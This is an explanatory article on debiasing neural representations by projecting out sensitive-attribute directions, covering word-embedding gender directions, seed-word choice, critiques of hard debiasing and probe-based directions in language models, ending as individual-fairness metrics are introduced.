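# Choosing sensitive attribute directions for debiasing learned representations

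## Representations, directions and projections

Debiasing by projection is a family of methods that aim to reduce the influence of characteristics such as gender, race or age on machine-learning systems. A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, called a vector, and simple arithmetic on the vector often reveals a personal characteristic of whoever wrote the input or appears in it. These methods estimate the part of the vector that carries the characteristic and subtract it. The best-known early version dates from 2016 and used vectors for single words. By 2026 researchers were trying the same idea inside large language models.

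A *sensitive attribute* is a characteristic that a decision should not depend on. The term "protected attribute" is narrower and refers to one that a law names. Anyone who uses projection has to decide which sensitive attributes to address, and then which directions in the representation correspond to each one. Most of the difficulty is in these two decisions, since the subtraction itself is one line of algebra.

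### What a representation is

A *representation* is the vector (an ordered list of numbers) that a model computes for an input. In the simplest case, the input is a word. The program word2vec learns from which words occur near each other in text and assigns each word one fixed vector, usually called an "embedding". *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) studied word2vec embeddings of 3 million words and phrases from Google News, each with 300 numbers. In these embeddings, words with similar meanings have similar vectors, and differences between vectors reflect relations between words. For example, "man" minus "woman" is close to both "king" minus "queen" and "computer programmer" minus "homemaker".

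A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and updates each token's vector layer by layer. This vector, the token's representation, depends on the layer and the preceding text, so "bank" has one representation after "river" and another after "savings". OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, for example, has 24 layers and uses 2,880 numbers per token (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025, *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*).

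A model like this has no single vector for a whole sentence, so researchers make one. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti use the last token's vector, because by then the model has processed everything before it. Others average the vectors of all the tokens, as *It's How You Ask* (2026) does in an experiment on gendered wording. Averaging discards the order of the vectors. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) average over time to get one vector per speech recording, and they list the loss of temporal structure as a limitation.

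All of these systems can encode gender in their vectors without a field marked "gender". Bouchaud and Ramaciotti trained classifiers on artificial conversations in which users stated their gender, race and class, then applied them to conversations in which users gave only a name. On Magistral, a French model, the classifiers reached an AUC of 0.989 for the gender that census data associate with a first name, and 0.984 for the race associated with a last name. (AUC is the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other; 0.5 is guessing.) In the Chinese model Qwen3 14B, the gender score for an occupation had a rank correlation of 0.866 with the share of women in that occupation. For OLMo, a small model with public training data, the scores also correlated with how often the training text linked each occupation to women, which suggests that the association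 comes from that text.

Some of this information is available from the wording alone, without a neural network. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) revisits a 2024 experiment in which classifiers predicted a user's age, gender, education and social status from a chatbot's internal vectors with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. Classifiers using only counts of words and letter sequences in the users' messages reach 0.91 to 0.98. However, a model role-played these users, and part of what the classifiers detected was that model's writing style. When the count-based classifiers were trained on one model's conversations and tested on another's, their accuracy fell to 0.76–0.90.

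Even if a sensitive attribute is deleted from a form, a model may still be able to infer it from the other fields. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 620 résumés with identical language skills that differed only in a closing paragraph on community work and interests. Nine language models named the intended ethnic or cultural background in 75.7% of cases on average. They were always right when the paragraph was explicit, and right between 8.6% and 69.0% of the time when the hints were faint. A feature that can be used to infer a sensitive attribute is called a *proxy*.

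### The arithmetic

The *dot product* of two vectors multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results, so (3, 4)·(1, 0) = 3×1 + 4×0 = 3. The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself, which for (3, 4) is 5. Dividing the dot product of two vectors by both their lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them. This cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular, or *orthogonal*.

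A *direction* is a vector of length 1. If v is a direction and x a representation, then v·x measures how far x extends along v, and the vector (v·x)v is the component of x along v. *Projection*, as the debiasing literature uses the word, removes that component:

x′ = x − (v·x)v

Take x = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0). The dot product is 3, the component is (3, 0), and what remains is (0, 4). Every vector that goes through this operation ends up with 0 as its first entry, so nothing that reads only the first entry can tell two of them apart any more. (A mathematician would call this the orthogonal projection onto everything perpendicular to v.)

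One direction may not be enough, in which case we can project out a *subspace*, the set of all combinations of several directions. Two directions span a plane through the origin, and three span a three-dimensional space. To project out a subspace, we choose orthogonal unit vectors v₁, …, vₖ that span it and subtract the component of x along each. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix V, the formula becomes x′ = (I − VVᵀ)x, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged.

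*Covariance* measures how two quantities vary together. It is calculated by multiplying the two quantities' deviations from their own averages for each example, then averaging the products over all examples. A representation with d entries has a d-by-d covariance matrix Σ, with one number for each pair of entries, and the variance, or spread, of the data along a direction v is vᵀΣv. The covariance between an entry and the attribute, coded 0 or 1, is zero exactly when the two groups have the same average on that entry.

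### Probe weights and mean differences

Where does v come from? One source is a *linear probe*, a linear classifier that predicts the attribute from representations. In the common logistic form, the probe computes a score w·h + b for each representation h and squashes it into a probability p between 0 and 1. Training starts from labelled examples, with y = 1 for one group and y = 0 for the other, and adjusts the weights w and the offset b to make the average of

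−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

as small as possible. This penalises confident wrong answers heavily. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, add the usual second term, (α/2)‖w‖², which discourages large weights, and choose its strength α on data that they keep apart from the final test. They also rescale every entry to a common spread before training. Anyone who does this has to divide each weight by that entry's original spread afterwards, or the direction will not fit the original representations.

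The *weight vector* w is perpendicular to the boundary between the probe's two classes. Moving a representation along w raises the score more than moving it the same distance in any other direction, so w, scaled to length 1, is a candidate for the attribute's direction.

The other candidate is the *mean difference*, which is the average representation of one group minus the average representation of the other. It requires no training. Rathore, Dev and colleagues (2021), who present *VERB*, a visual tool for comparing debiasing methods, point out that the two groups don't need to be the same size or come in matched pairs.

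Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a mean difference and a probe's weight vector are different mathematical objects, although both are stored as lists of d numbers and are easily mistaken for two estimates of the same thing. A mean difference is a displacement between points, while a weight vector is a rule for scoring them. Doubling the first entry of every representation therefore doubles the first entry of the mean difference, but the probe's first weight must halve to keep its scores the same.

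The weight vector and the mean difference can point in different directions. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the cosine between them averages 0.99 for compassion in a Llama model but 0.80 for honesty in a Qwen model. Mehrafarin and Konstas used probes to predict whether an internal state leads to a correct answer, and found that the weight vector was far from the mean difference in both models they tested.

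### Which attributes, and which directions

The choice of direction can determine whether projection removes the attribute, and what else it removes. Suppose the earlier vector (3, 4) is the average of one group, (−3, −4) is the average of another, and every person's vector equals their group's average. The first entry alone separates the groups perfectly, but projecting out (1, 0) moves them to (0, 4) and (0, −4), where they are as easy to separate as before. The mean difference is (6, 8), or (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. Projecting out that direction moves both groups to (0, 0), which removes the attribute along with anything else that varied along the same line.

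The attributes must be chosen before any direction is computed. Rathore and colleagues illustrate this with an unusual attribute, royalty. They take the direction from "man" and "woman" to "king" and "queen", along which "majestic" and "fancy" fall on the royal side, and project it out of a set of word vectors. Gender was not among the chosen attributes, and gender associations remain in the vectors. "Important" and "obnoxious" still lean towards the male words, and "considerate" and "attentive" towards the female ones.

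Choosing an attribute also means choosing its categories, and a direction built from two categories describes the contrast between them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti coded gender as male or female, race as Black or White, and class as rich or poor, and they acknowledge that this misses much of how people differ.

### Three aims of debiasing

People who want to debias a representation may have different goals, and a method that achieves one goal can fail at another.

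One aim of debiasing is *concept erasure*, which means making the attribute impossible to predict from the representation. Most methods target only *linear guardedness*, meaning that no linear classifier predicts the attribute better than a constant guess.

A different aim is to keep the attribute from affecting a decision. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, use the example of a model that screens résumés. The model can still represent the applicant's gender in its vectors, but it should give the same score if only the gender changes. Complete erasure would also achieve this, at least for everything computed from the erased vectors, but it would remove information that other tasks may need.

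Bolukbasi and colleagues, who built the first widely known gender direction, set out to remove stereotyped associations, such as the one between "receptionist" and "female", and keep those that belong to a word's definition, such as the one between "queen" and "female". Gender therefore has to remain readable for some words. Rathore and colleagues describe a later method with a similar aim, OSCaR, which keeps both gender and occupation in the vectors and rotates the vectors until the two directions are orthogonal.

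Experiments confirm that a model does not always use the information one can read from it. In *It's How You Ask*, a probe on a small Llama model recovers the gender of the name at the end of a message with 71.7% accuracy, yet changing the name has no effect on the replies. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, swapped the whole demographic identity in prompts that asked a model to predict survey answers, and the predictions moved by less than 2% of their error. Chen and Xiao also found no detectable effect of cultural background on résumé screening, but this is weaker evidence because most of their models shortlisted every candidate, which left little room for an effect to show. In other cases, a model clearly does use the information. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti pushed a model's internal vectors along the race direction, its guesses about where a user's parents came from shifted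 from Nigeria towards France.

Shifting representations along an attribute direction can change a probe's output without improving the model's behaviour. Bourrel and colleagues shifted a speech recogniser's representations of male speakers' recordings along a male-to-female direction, hoping to reduce its errors. The proportion of recordings classified as female by a probe at the next layer rose from 8.09% to 99.87%, but the word error rate also rose slightly, from 36.76% to 36.88%.

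### The linear assumption

All of this assumes that an attribute occupies a few directions, so that removing those directions removes the attribute. This assumption can be false. For example, if one group lies at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and another at (0, 1) and (0, −1), both means are (0, 0), so the mean difference is zero and gives no direction to remove. The groups differ only in their covariances, but squaring the first entry still separates them without error.

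Researchers call the general version the *linear representation hypothesis*. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which networks represent every feature they use as a direction, from a weak form, in which they represent some features that way. The strong form has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle in some language models. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute because it allows for features that networks don't represent as directions.

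Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset. This seems right for debiasing, because "gender" already covers several features. They cite one study of the step from "king" to "queen" and another of gender bias in sentences about a nurse, and a direction that fits the first may not fit the second. Attributes also differ in how well linear probes can predict them. Bourrel and colleagues tested three speech recognisers, and their best probes scored 0.92 to 0.94 for the speaker's sex, where chance is 0.50, but only 0.35 to 0.40 for five age bands, where chance is 0.20. The best layer changed with both the attribute and the model.

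A perfect probe score shows that one direction is enough to read the attribute, but not that removing this direction makes the attribute unreadable. Finding out how many directions must be removed requires training a new probe after the removal.

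## Gender directions built from word pairs, 2016 to 2021

The simplest gender direction is the difference between two word vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted "he" from "she" and measured where the names of occupations fell along the result. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" lay furthest towards "she", and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" furthest towards "he". Ten American crowd workers judged whether each occupation was stereotypically female, male or neutral, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.51 with these positions. The occupations came out in a similar order (rank correlation 0.81) in vectors that a different program, GloVe, produced from web pages.

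One pair is an unreliable basis for a direction, though. "Man" is also an exclamation and a verb, and people can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" one. Pairs also differ in their associations, and "babysit" is much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", a wider gap than for other pairs. The differences between paired words are therefore not parallel, so Bolukbasi and colleagues combined ten of them. Words hand-picked to define an attribute in this way are called *seed words*, and much of the later research is about how to choose them.

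### Ten pairs, one direction

Three of the ten pairs were pronouns (she–he, her–his and herself–himself), two were family terms (mother–father and daughter–son), four were general words for people (woman–man, girl–boy, gal–guy and female–male), and one was a pair of first names (Mary–John). To check the pairs, the researchers asked crowd workers for words that are female or male by definition, such as "waitress", and words that are female or male by stereotype, such as "sewing". They kept the 50 most frequent female and 50 most frequent male words of each kind. For each pair, they then guessed a word's gender by which member of the pair it was closer to. For words gendered by definition, accuracy ranged from 75% with Mary–John to 93% with daughter–son and herself–himself. For stereotyped words, it ranged from 75% with female–male to 91% with daughter–son. The pairs therefore predict stereotypes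 about as well as definitions, and any direction built from them mixes the two.

To combine the pairs, let aᵢ and bᵢ be the vectors of the two words in pair i, and let μᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ)/2 be their midpoint. Subtracting the midpoint from both words ("centring" the pair) removes what they have in common. What remains is half the difference dᵢ = aᵢ − bᵢ, with a plus sign for one word and a minus sign for the other. The method then computes the matrix

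C = Σᵢ ½[(aᵢ − μᵢ)(aᵢ − μᵢ)ᵀ + (bᵢ − μᵢ)(bᵢ − μᵢ)ᵀ] = ¼ Σᵢ dᵢdᵢᵀ

The gender direction g is the unit vector that maximizes gᵀCg, so the squared projections of the ten differences onto g have a larger sum than along any other line. This vector is the first *principal component*. Each later component maximizes the same quantity among directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Ten pairs yield at most ten components, and each accounts for a share of the total variance.

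In the Google News embedding, the first component explained more than half of the variance, and each of the others explained far less. With ten random vectors, the shares decline gradually from one component to the next. Bolukbasi and colleagues concluded that a single direction largely captures gender. Their formulas also allow a subspace of k components, but they used k = 1.

### Neutralise and equalise

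The debiasing itself has two steps, and together they are known as *hard debiasing*. Write w_B for the component of a word vector w inside the gender subspace B. With one direction, this is just (w·g)g. The first step, *neutralise*, applies to words that should have no gender. It projects out the gender component and rescales the rest to length 1:

w′ = (w − w_B) / ‖w − w_B‖

The second step, *equalise*, applies to pairs such as grandmother and grandfather, which should keep their gender but differ in nothing else. Let μ be the midpoint of the pair, μ_B its component in the gender subspace and ν = μ − μ_B the remainder. Each word in the pair becomes

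w′ = ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) · (w_B − μ_B) / ‖w_B − μ_B‖

Both words now have the same non-gender part ν and lie at equal distances on either side of it. Suppose vectors have two entries and the first is gender, with "grandmother" at (0.6, 0.8), "grandfather" at (0, 1) and "babysit" at (0.8, 0.6). The dot product of "babysit" is 0.96 with "grandmother" and 0.60 with "grandfather". Neutralising moves "babysit" to (0, 1). The midpoint of the pair is (0.3, 0.9), so ν = (0, 0.9), and equalising moves "grandmother" to about (0.44, 0.9) and "grandfather" to about (−0.44, 0.9). The dot product of "babysit" with each word is now 0.9.

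Subtracting μ_B matters because both words in a pair can lie on the same side. In the Google News vectors, "male" and "female" both lean towards the female end, perhaps because people write "male nurse" more often than "female nurse". Rescaling them without subtracting μ_B would give them identical vectors.

The formulas also accept sets of three or more words, which attributes such as race or religion would need. But with a single direction, the last fraction can only equal g or −g, so three words would end up at two points. Rathore and colleagues therefore describe hard debiasing as a method for two-sided attributes.

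Equalising also destroys distinctions that some applications need, such as the legal sense of "grandfather". Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore offered a softer version, which applies one linear transformation to all the vectors. The transformation shrinks the gender components of neutral words while keeping the dot products between words close to their original values. This version removed less of the bias than hard debiasing did. Neither version did much harm to the embedding's general quality. Hard debiasing changed the scores on two word similarity tests from 62.3 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1, and the score on an analogy test stayed at 57.0.

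### Deciding which words keep their gender

Neutralising the whole vocabulary would also remove the gender of "queen", so someone has to list the exceptions. Bolukbasi and colleagues searched dictionary definitions for words such as "female", "brother" and "wife", then reviewed the results by hand and kept 218 words. They applied a strict rule, counting items of clothing as neutral because people of any gender can wear them. The list still includes "feminism", "diva", "dowry" and "viagra", and the researchers call the choice subjective.

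The 218 words came from a filtered vocabulary of 26,377, but the full embedding has 3 million entries. To cover the rest, the researchers trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the examples on both sides. It extended the list to 6,449 gender-specific words. Its accuracy was above 99%, but accuracy is a poor measure when fewer than 1% of the words are gender-specific. The F-score, which accounts for both missed words and words wrongly labeled gender-specific, was only 0.627, where 1 is perfect.

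With the list in place, they tested the result on analogies. A program searched for pairs of similar words whose difference points in nearly the same direction as "she" minus "he", and ten crowd workers rated each of the top 150. Before debiasing, a majority judged 29 of them (19%) to be stereotypes, among them "nurse" and "surgeon". After hard debiasing, the figure was 6%, or nine pairs. (The paper describes a majority as five or more raters, but the ratings in its appendix match these figures only at six or more. At five, the counts would be 38 and 13, which is a similar drop.)

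Part of this improvement follows from the algebra. Neutralised words have no component along g, so neither does the difference between two of them. Equalising makes "she" minus "he" parallel to g, so a pair of neutralised words scores exactly zero and can't appear in the results. Each of the nine remaining stereotypes contains a word from the list of exceptions, as in "hostess" and "bartender" or "maid" and "housekeeper", which fits this explanation. The test is therefore better evidence about the list than about the neutral words.

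Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, also checked the list. They took analogies that people had already classified as appropriate or biased and counted how many still held after debiasing. Among strongly gendered analogies, only 16.5% of the appropriate ones survived, compared with 80.0% of the biased ones, the reverse of what debiasing should achieve. They blame the classifier, whose list of gender-specific terms contains "wolf_cub" and "Au_Lait". Their own version kept the projection but replaced the classifier with a simple rule. They built one direction from definitional pairs such as man–woman and another from biased pairs such as doctor–midwife, and neutralised a word only if its projection onto the second was larger. This kept 94.9% of the appropriate analogies and 36.7% of the biased ones. The improvement is large, though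 the comparison may favour the rule because they used biased analogies to build it.

Analogies are also weak evidence of bias. To complete "man is to computer programmer as woman is to", a program looks for the word closest to "computer programmer" − "man" + "woman". The vectors for "man" and "woman" are very similar, so the result stays close to "computer programmer". The program is not allowed to return "computer programmer" itself, so it returns a close neighbour. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, conclude that the famous answer, "homemaker", reflects this similarity and not a social bias. They argue that such analogies are a poor way to detect bias, but don't claim that embeddings are free of it.

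### What projection leaves behind

Bolukbasi and colleagues used the term *indirect bias* for associations between words that arise through gender without a direct link to "he" or "she". As an example, they ranked occupations between "softball" and "football". "Receptionist" was among the five closest to the "softball" end, and by their measure gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". The measure compares the two words' dot product before and after removing the gender direction g and rescaling. After hard debiasing, "receptionist" was no longer in the top five, but "bookkeeper" still was.

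Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested this on a larger scale. They set aside the words that should keep their gender and ranked the rest by their original projection on "he" minus "she". They then grouped the debiased vectors of the 500 most female-leaning and 500 most male-leaning words into two clusters, without using the words' original leanings. The clusters matched those leanings with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before debiasing.

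In a second experiment, they trained a classifier on the debiased vectors of 1,000 words and tested it on 4,000 others. It predicted their original gender leaning with 88.88% accuracy, down from 98.25% before debiasing. They also counted how many of each profession's 100 nearest neighbours had originally leaned male. The correlation between this count and the profession's original leaning fell only from 0.747 to 0.606. For example, "nurse" is still near "receptionist" and "caregiver" after debiasing, although it no longer leans towards "she".

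The same tests gave similar results for an embedding whose designers had tried to confine gender to one entry of each vector during training. Without that entry, the classifier still reached 96.53% accuracy. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's association with gender but does not determine that association.

High clustering accuracy doesn't prove that the remaining information is only about gender. The most male-leaning words included "rookie", "training_camp" and "journeyman", and the most female-leaning included "mums", "bra" and "breastfeeding". Sports words would cluster together even in a society without gender stereotypes, and Bolukbasi and colleagues had already warned that "mathematician" and "geometry" are both male-leaning but similar for good reasons.

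This objection has limited force when the goal is to prevent discrimination. Gonen and Goldberg give the example of a classifier that learns from biased hiring data to favor male applicants. It can do so without the word "he" if other words in the résumé provide the same cue, and the experiments show that the debiased vectors still contain such cues.

### What one can prove about projection

Ethayarajh and colleagues proved the same year that projection debiases word vectors, but they used a narrower definition of bias than Gonen and Goldberg did, whose results seem to contradict the theorem.

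Word2vec learns two vectors for each word: the word vector w that people use, and a context vector w̃ for the word's role as a neighbour of other words. Under ideal conditions, the dot product w·x̃ equals a score M(w, x) for how strongly w and x occur together in the text. Ethayarajh and colleagues call w unbiased with respect to the pair he–she if M(w, he) = M(w, she), so that swapping the two scores would change nothing. The argument then takes three steps:

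1. The two scores are equal exactly when w is orthogonal to the difference between the context vectors of "he" and "she".
2. If all context vectors are the same multiple of the corresponding word vectors, this is the same as being orthogonal to "he" minus "she" in the ordinary vectors.
3. Projecting out the span of all the seed differences makes w orthogonal to each of them, so it is unbiased with respect to every seed pair.

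Under these conditions, projection has the same effect as training on a text in which neutral words occur equally often with both words in each pair.

Hard debiasing as Bolukbasi and colleagues ran it doesn't meet the proof's conditions. The proof requires removing the span of all the differences, which has up to ten dimensions for ten pairs, but they removed only the first component. The proof also requires vectors at their original lengths, because the lengths carry information about co-occurrence. They had rescaled every vector to length 1. Real embeddings also reproduce the co-occurrence scores only approximately.

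Even where the conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the seed pairs. If we debias "nurse" with respect to man–woman, it may still lean towards one side of policeman–policewoman, because the two difference vectors need not be parallel. The definition also allows "nurse" to stay close to "receptionist". Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest this may explain why Gonen and Goldberg could still cluster words by gender. The theorem and the experiments are compatible because projection can equalise a word's relation to the seeds while leaving its relations to all other words almost unchanged.

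### Linear, but more than one direction

Another possible explanation is that the linear assumption is false for gender. Vargas and Cotterell (2020) tested this in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation* with a nonlinear version of hard debiasing. They showed that the original method is a form of principal component analysis, which has a standard nonlinear extension. This extension maps each vector x to Φ(x) in a space with many more dimensions and finds the principal components there. A flat subspace in the larger space can correspond to a curved surface in the original one. A simple formula called a *kernel* gives the dot products in the larger space, which are all the method needs, so it never has to compute Φ(x) itself.

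They compared several kernels with the linear method, neutralising all words and skipping the equalise step. The table shows results on the Google News vectors for the linear method and the radial basis function, a common kernel whose value depends on the distance between two vectors.

| Test (lower means less bias) | Original | Linear | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association of male and female names with career and family | 1.622 | 1.327 | 1.321 |
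| Correlation between a profession's original leaning and its male neighbours | 0.740 | 0.675 | 0.678 |
| Accuracy of a classifier predicting a word's original leaning | 0.974 | 0.702 | 0.716 |

The nonlinear version did not really improve the results, and on GloVe vectors one kernel did much worse than the linear method, leaving classifier accuracy at 91.4% rather than 75.7%. Vargas and Cotterell conclude that a linear subspace is a suitable way to represent gender bias, though they add that another nonlinear technique might do better.

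Their results support this conclusion only in part. Both versions learn from the same ten seed pairs, which are very few for a nonlinear method to learn a curved shape from. After the linear method, the classifier still scored 70.2%, when guessing would give 50%. (Gonen and Goldberg's 88.88% came from vectors prepared differently, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.) The experiment does show that using a nonlinear method with the same seeds doesn't remove the remaining information.

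Gender can be encoded linearly and still survive the removal of one direction. Suppose the first entry of each word's vector measures how much closer the word is to "she" than to "he", and the second measures how much closer it is to care work than to construction. "Nurse" is at (1, 1), "nanny" at (0.8, 1), "carpenter" at (−1, −1) and "builder" at (−0.8, −1). Projecting out the first entry leaves "nurse" and "nanny" at (0, 1) and "carpenter" and "builder" at (0, −1). A straight line still separates the female-leaning words from the male-leaning ones because the second entry is correlated with the first.

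This reading fits all the findings so far. The first component can explain most of the variance among ten pairs of definitional words because those pairs differ mainly in the way pronouns and family terms do. Stereotypes about work, sport or clothing can lie along other directions, along which the ten pairs hardly differ. However, Gonen and Goldberg's classifier could draw curved boundaries, so their experiment doesn't show whether the remaining information is linear. Later methods replaced hand-picked directions with learned ones and checked for remaining linear information by training a new linear classifier after each projection.

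Removing the second direction would make the original gender leaning harder to predict, but it would also remove the difference between care work and construction, which an application may need.

### How much depends on the seeds

If the differences between paired words were parallel, any pair would do. Ethayarajh and colleagues made this argument for a measure they proposed, the *relational inner product association* (RIPA). For a single pair (x, y), it is the dot product of a word vector with the direction from y to x:

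RIPA(w) = w · (x − y) / ‖x − y‖

They expected that replacing man–woman with king–queen would have a negligible effect, provided that the pairs have roughly the same difference.

Zhang and colleagues found that this condition often fails. They scored 320 professions with each of the ten pairs separately. By RIPA, "surgeon" leans male with she–he but female with woman–man. Only about a quarter of the professions leaned the same way for all ten pairs. Some of these reversals must involve professions with scores near zero, where a small shift can change the sign. But in 66% of the comparisons between pairs, a profession's score changed by more than one standard deviation of the scores across the vocabulary.

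Capitalization and plural forms also changed the results. With another common measure, which compares a word's cosine similarity to each member of the pair, the results for gal–guy and Gal–Guy agreed barely more than chance would predict. "Surgeon" leaned male, but its plural leaned female. Combining ten pairs averages out some of this noise, which was the original reason for combining them, but Zhang and colleagues point out that nobody had explained the choice of these ten.

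Researchers can change the result of a bias test by choosing different seed words. The most common bias measure is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in 2017. It compares two sets of target words by their average cosine similarity to two sets of attribute words. Ethayarajh and colleagues used it to compare "door" with "curtain", and found that "door" was significantly more male than "curtain" when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but significantly more female when they were "man" and "woman".

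The reported effect size was the maximum in both cases. WEAT divides the difference between the two targets' scores by the standard deviation of all target scores. With only two targets, the standard deviation is half the difference, so the ratio is always 2 or −2. WEAT also implicitly assumes that the paired attribute words are equally frequent. If they aren't, a word can score as biased even though it has the same relation to both.

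Random variation in training is a smaller problem. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, trained 32 embeddings for each combination of three text collections and two algorithms, and scored words with 23 gender pairs. Most scores were consistent across training runs, with more exceptions among rare words. The choice of scoring rule mattered more. Three common rules agreed poorly on most individual words, although their scores still correlated at 0.84 to 0.92 across words.

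### Where seed words come from

In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 sets of seed words from 18 highly cited papers and traced where the sets came from. Many of the papers drew on more than one source, and each source has its own risks.

| Source of the seeds | Papers (of 18) | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted from the text under study | 7 | Unintended words slip in unless someone checks |
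| Reused from earlier bias research | 7 | Frequencies and meanings differ in the new text |
| Borrowed from psychology or other social sciences | 6 | Earlier validation may not be sound or may not carry over |
| Chosen by the researchers | 5 | The researchers' own biases |
| Taken from dictionaries and lexicons | 3 | Validated for other kinds of text |
| Crowdsourced | 2 | Workers supply stereotypes as seeds |
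| Taken from census or similar data | 2 | Mostly American, with crude categories |

Some word sets contain the associations they are supposed to measure. One set for domestic work includes "mom" and "mum", so women would score as domestic by definition. A set for ugliness contains "fat" and "wrinkled". One set for "female" begins with "baker", "counselor" and "nanny", so a direction built from it would encode a stereotype about jobs as the meaning of "female".

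Antoniak and Mimno tested how well a set works by ranking the whole vocabulary along the resulting direction and measuring how far apart the two groups of seeds were, on a scale from 0 to 1. In vectors trained on Wikipedia articles, one gender set built from family words such as "sister" and "brother" scored 0.909. Another, with rarer words such as "sororal" and "fraternal", scored 0.375. Lists of surnames for Black and White Americans scored 0.050, partly because both contain "Harris" and "Robinson". Projecting out a direction like that would remove little information about race.

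The first principal component of the differences between paired words depends on how the words are paired as well as which words are used. In a two-dimensional example where the first coordinate is gender and the second is royalty, "she" is at (1, 0), "he" at (−1, 0), "queen" at (1, 3) and "king" at (−1, 3). Pairing she–he and queen–king gives two identical differences, (2, 0), so the first component is gender. Pairing she–king and queen–he gives (2, −3) and (2, 3). The squared differences then sum to 8 for gender and 18 for royalty, so the first component is royalty, and it still explains 69% of the variance. The mean difference between the female and male words is (2, 0) under both pairings, because an average doesn't depend on how the words are matched.

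Real embeddings behave similarly. Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the ten original gender pairs in vectors trained on *New York Times* articles from spring 2016. The first component no longer dominated, and "father" and "mother" lay at the same end of it. But a large first component does not prove that the words are well paired. When they shuffled a set of social class pairs such as richest–poorest, the first component explained more variance than it did with the intended pairs.

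The gender direction also depends on the text used to train the vectors. In the correctly paired *New York Times* vectors, the female end of the direction had "herself", "her" and "pregnant", while the male end had "his" and "himself" but also "baseball", "pitching" and "Syndergaard", a baseball player's name. Projecting out this direction would remove some information about baseball along with gender. Another comparison measured how closely several published sets of female seeds were associated with unpleasant words in two collections of book reviews. The sets roughly agreed in reviews of romance novels but varied widely in reviews of history and biography, so a researcher comparing the two genres could reach different conclusions depending on the set.

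In *[Re] Badder Seeds*, Van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022) rewrote the code, having no access to the original, and mostly confirmed these findings, including the main claim that results depend heavily on seeds. Antoniak and Mimno had reported that the first component explains less variance when the two groups of seeds have similar vectors, with a correlation of −0.67 for artificial seed sets on Wikipedia text. Van der Togt and colleagues found the same pattern for Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, but it was absent or slightly reversed for book reviews.

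### What makes a seed set defensible

Antoniak and Mimno recommend tracing where seeds come from, testing them and publishing the full list with reasons. For debiasing, researchers should first establish what the seeds should represent. If the aim is to remove stereotypes, the seeds should differ in gender by definition, as "daughter" and "son" do, and should not include occupations or personality traits. The choice of two categories, female and male, also needs a justification.

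The next step is to check that both words in a pair are reasonably common in the text used to train the vectors, appear about equally often, and have no dominant second meaning there. By this standard, the original ten pairs are decent but uneven. Mary–John was the least accurate pair on words gendered by definition, and three pairs are forms of the same two pronouns, which gives pronouns extra weight in the resulting direction.

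The next step is to check the direction itself. Reading the words at both ends is quick and would have caught the baseball problem. Shuffling the pairs shows whether the first principal component depends on the intended contrast. If the words have no natural partners, as with first names, a method that needs no pairs is better, although the choice of formula still affects the result. Rathore and colleagues built directions from lists of male and female names, projected each one out and used the WEAT score to measure how strongly gendered words remained associated with stereotyped adjectives. The score fell from 1.587 to 1.17 with the first principal component of the names, to 1.10 with the mean difference and to 0.95 with a classifier's weight vector.

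A result should also hold when the seed words change. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) reports the minimum, median and maximum RIPA score for each word over all combinations of the female and male seed words. If the minimum and maximum have opposite signs, the data don't support calling the word female-leaning or male-leaning.

A seed set that is good for measuring gender may still be a poor choice for removing it. The last check is whether a newly trained classifier can predict gender from the debiased vectors of other words. These words must be outside the seed set because projection can succeed on the seeds by construction.

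## Classifier weights as sensitive directions in fairness metrics, 2019 to 2021

Between 2019 and 2021, researchers mostly at IBM and the University of Michigan used the weight vectors of classifiers that predict gender or race as sensitive directions. A bank's table of applicants has no natural pairs like the words "he" and "she", but the bank can train such a classifier if it knows the gender or race of some applicants. The researchers used these directions to define which people count as similar, and then trained models to treat similar people alike.

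### Individual fairness needs a metric

*Individual fairness* is the requirement that similar people get similar outcomes. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues formalised it in 2011. If h is a model and x₁ and x₂ are the data of two people, then every such pair must satisfy

d_y(h(x₁), h(x₂)) ≤ L · d_x(x₁, x₂)

Here d_y is the distance between two outputs, d_x is the distance between two people, and L is a constant. Two people at distance zero must get the same output.

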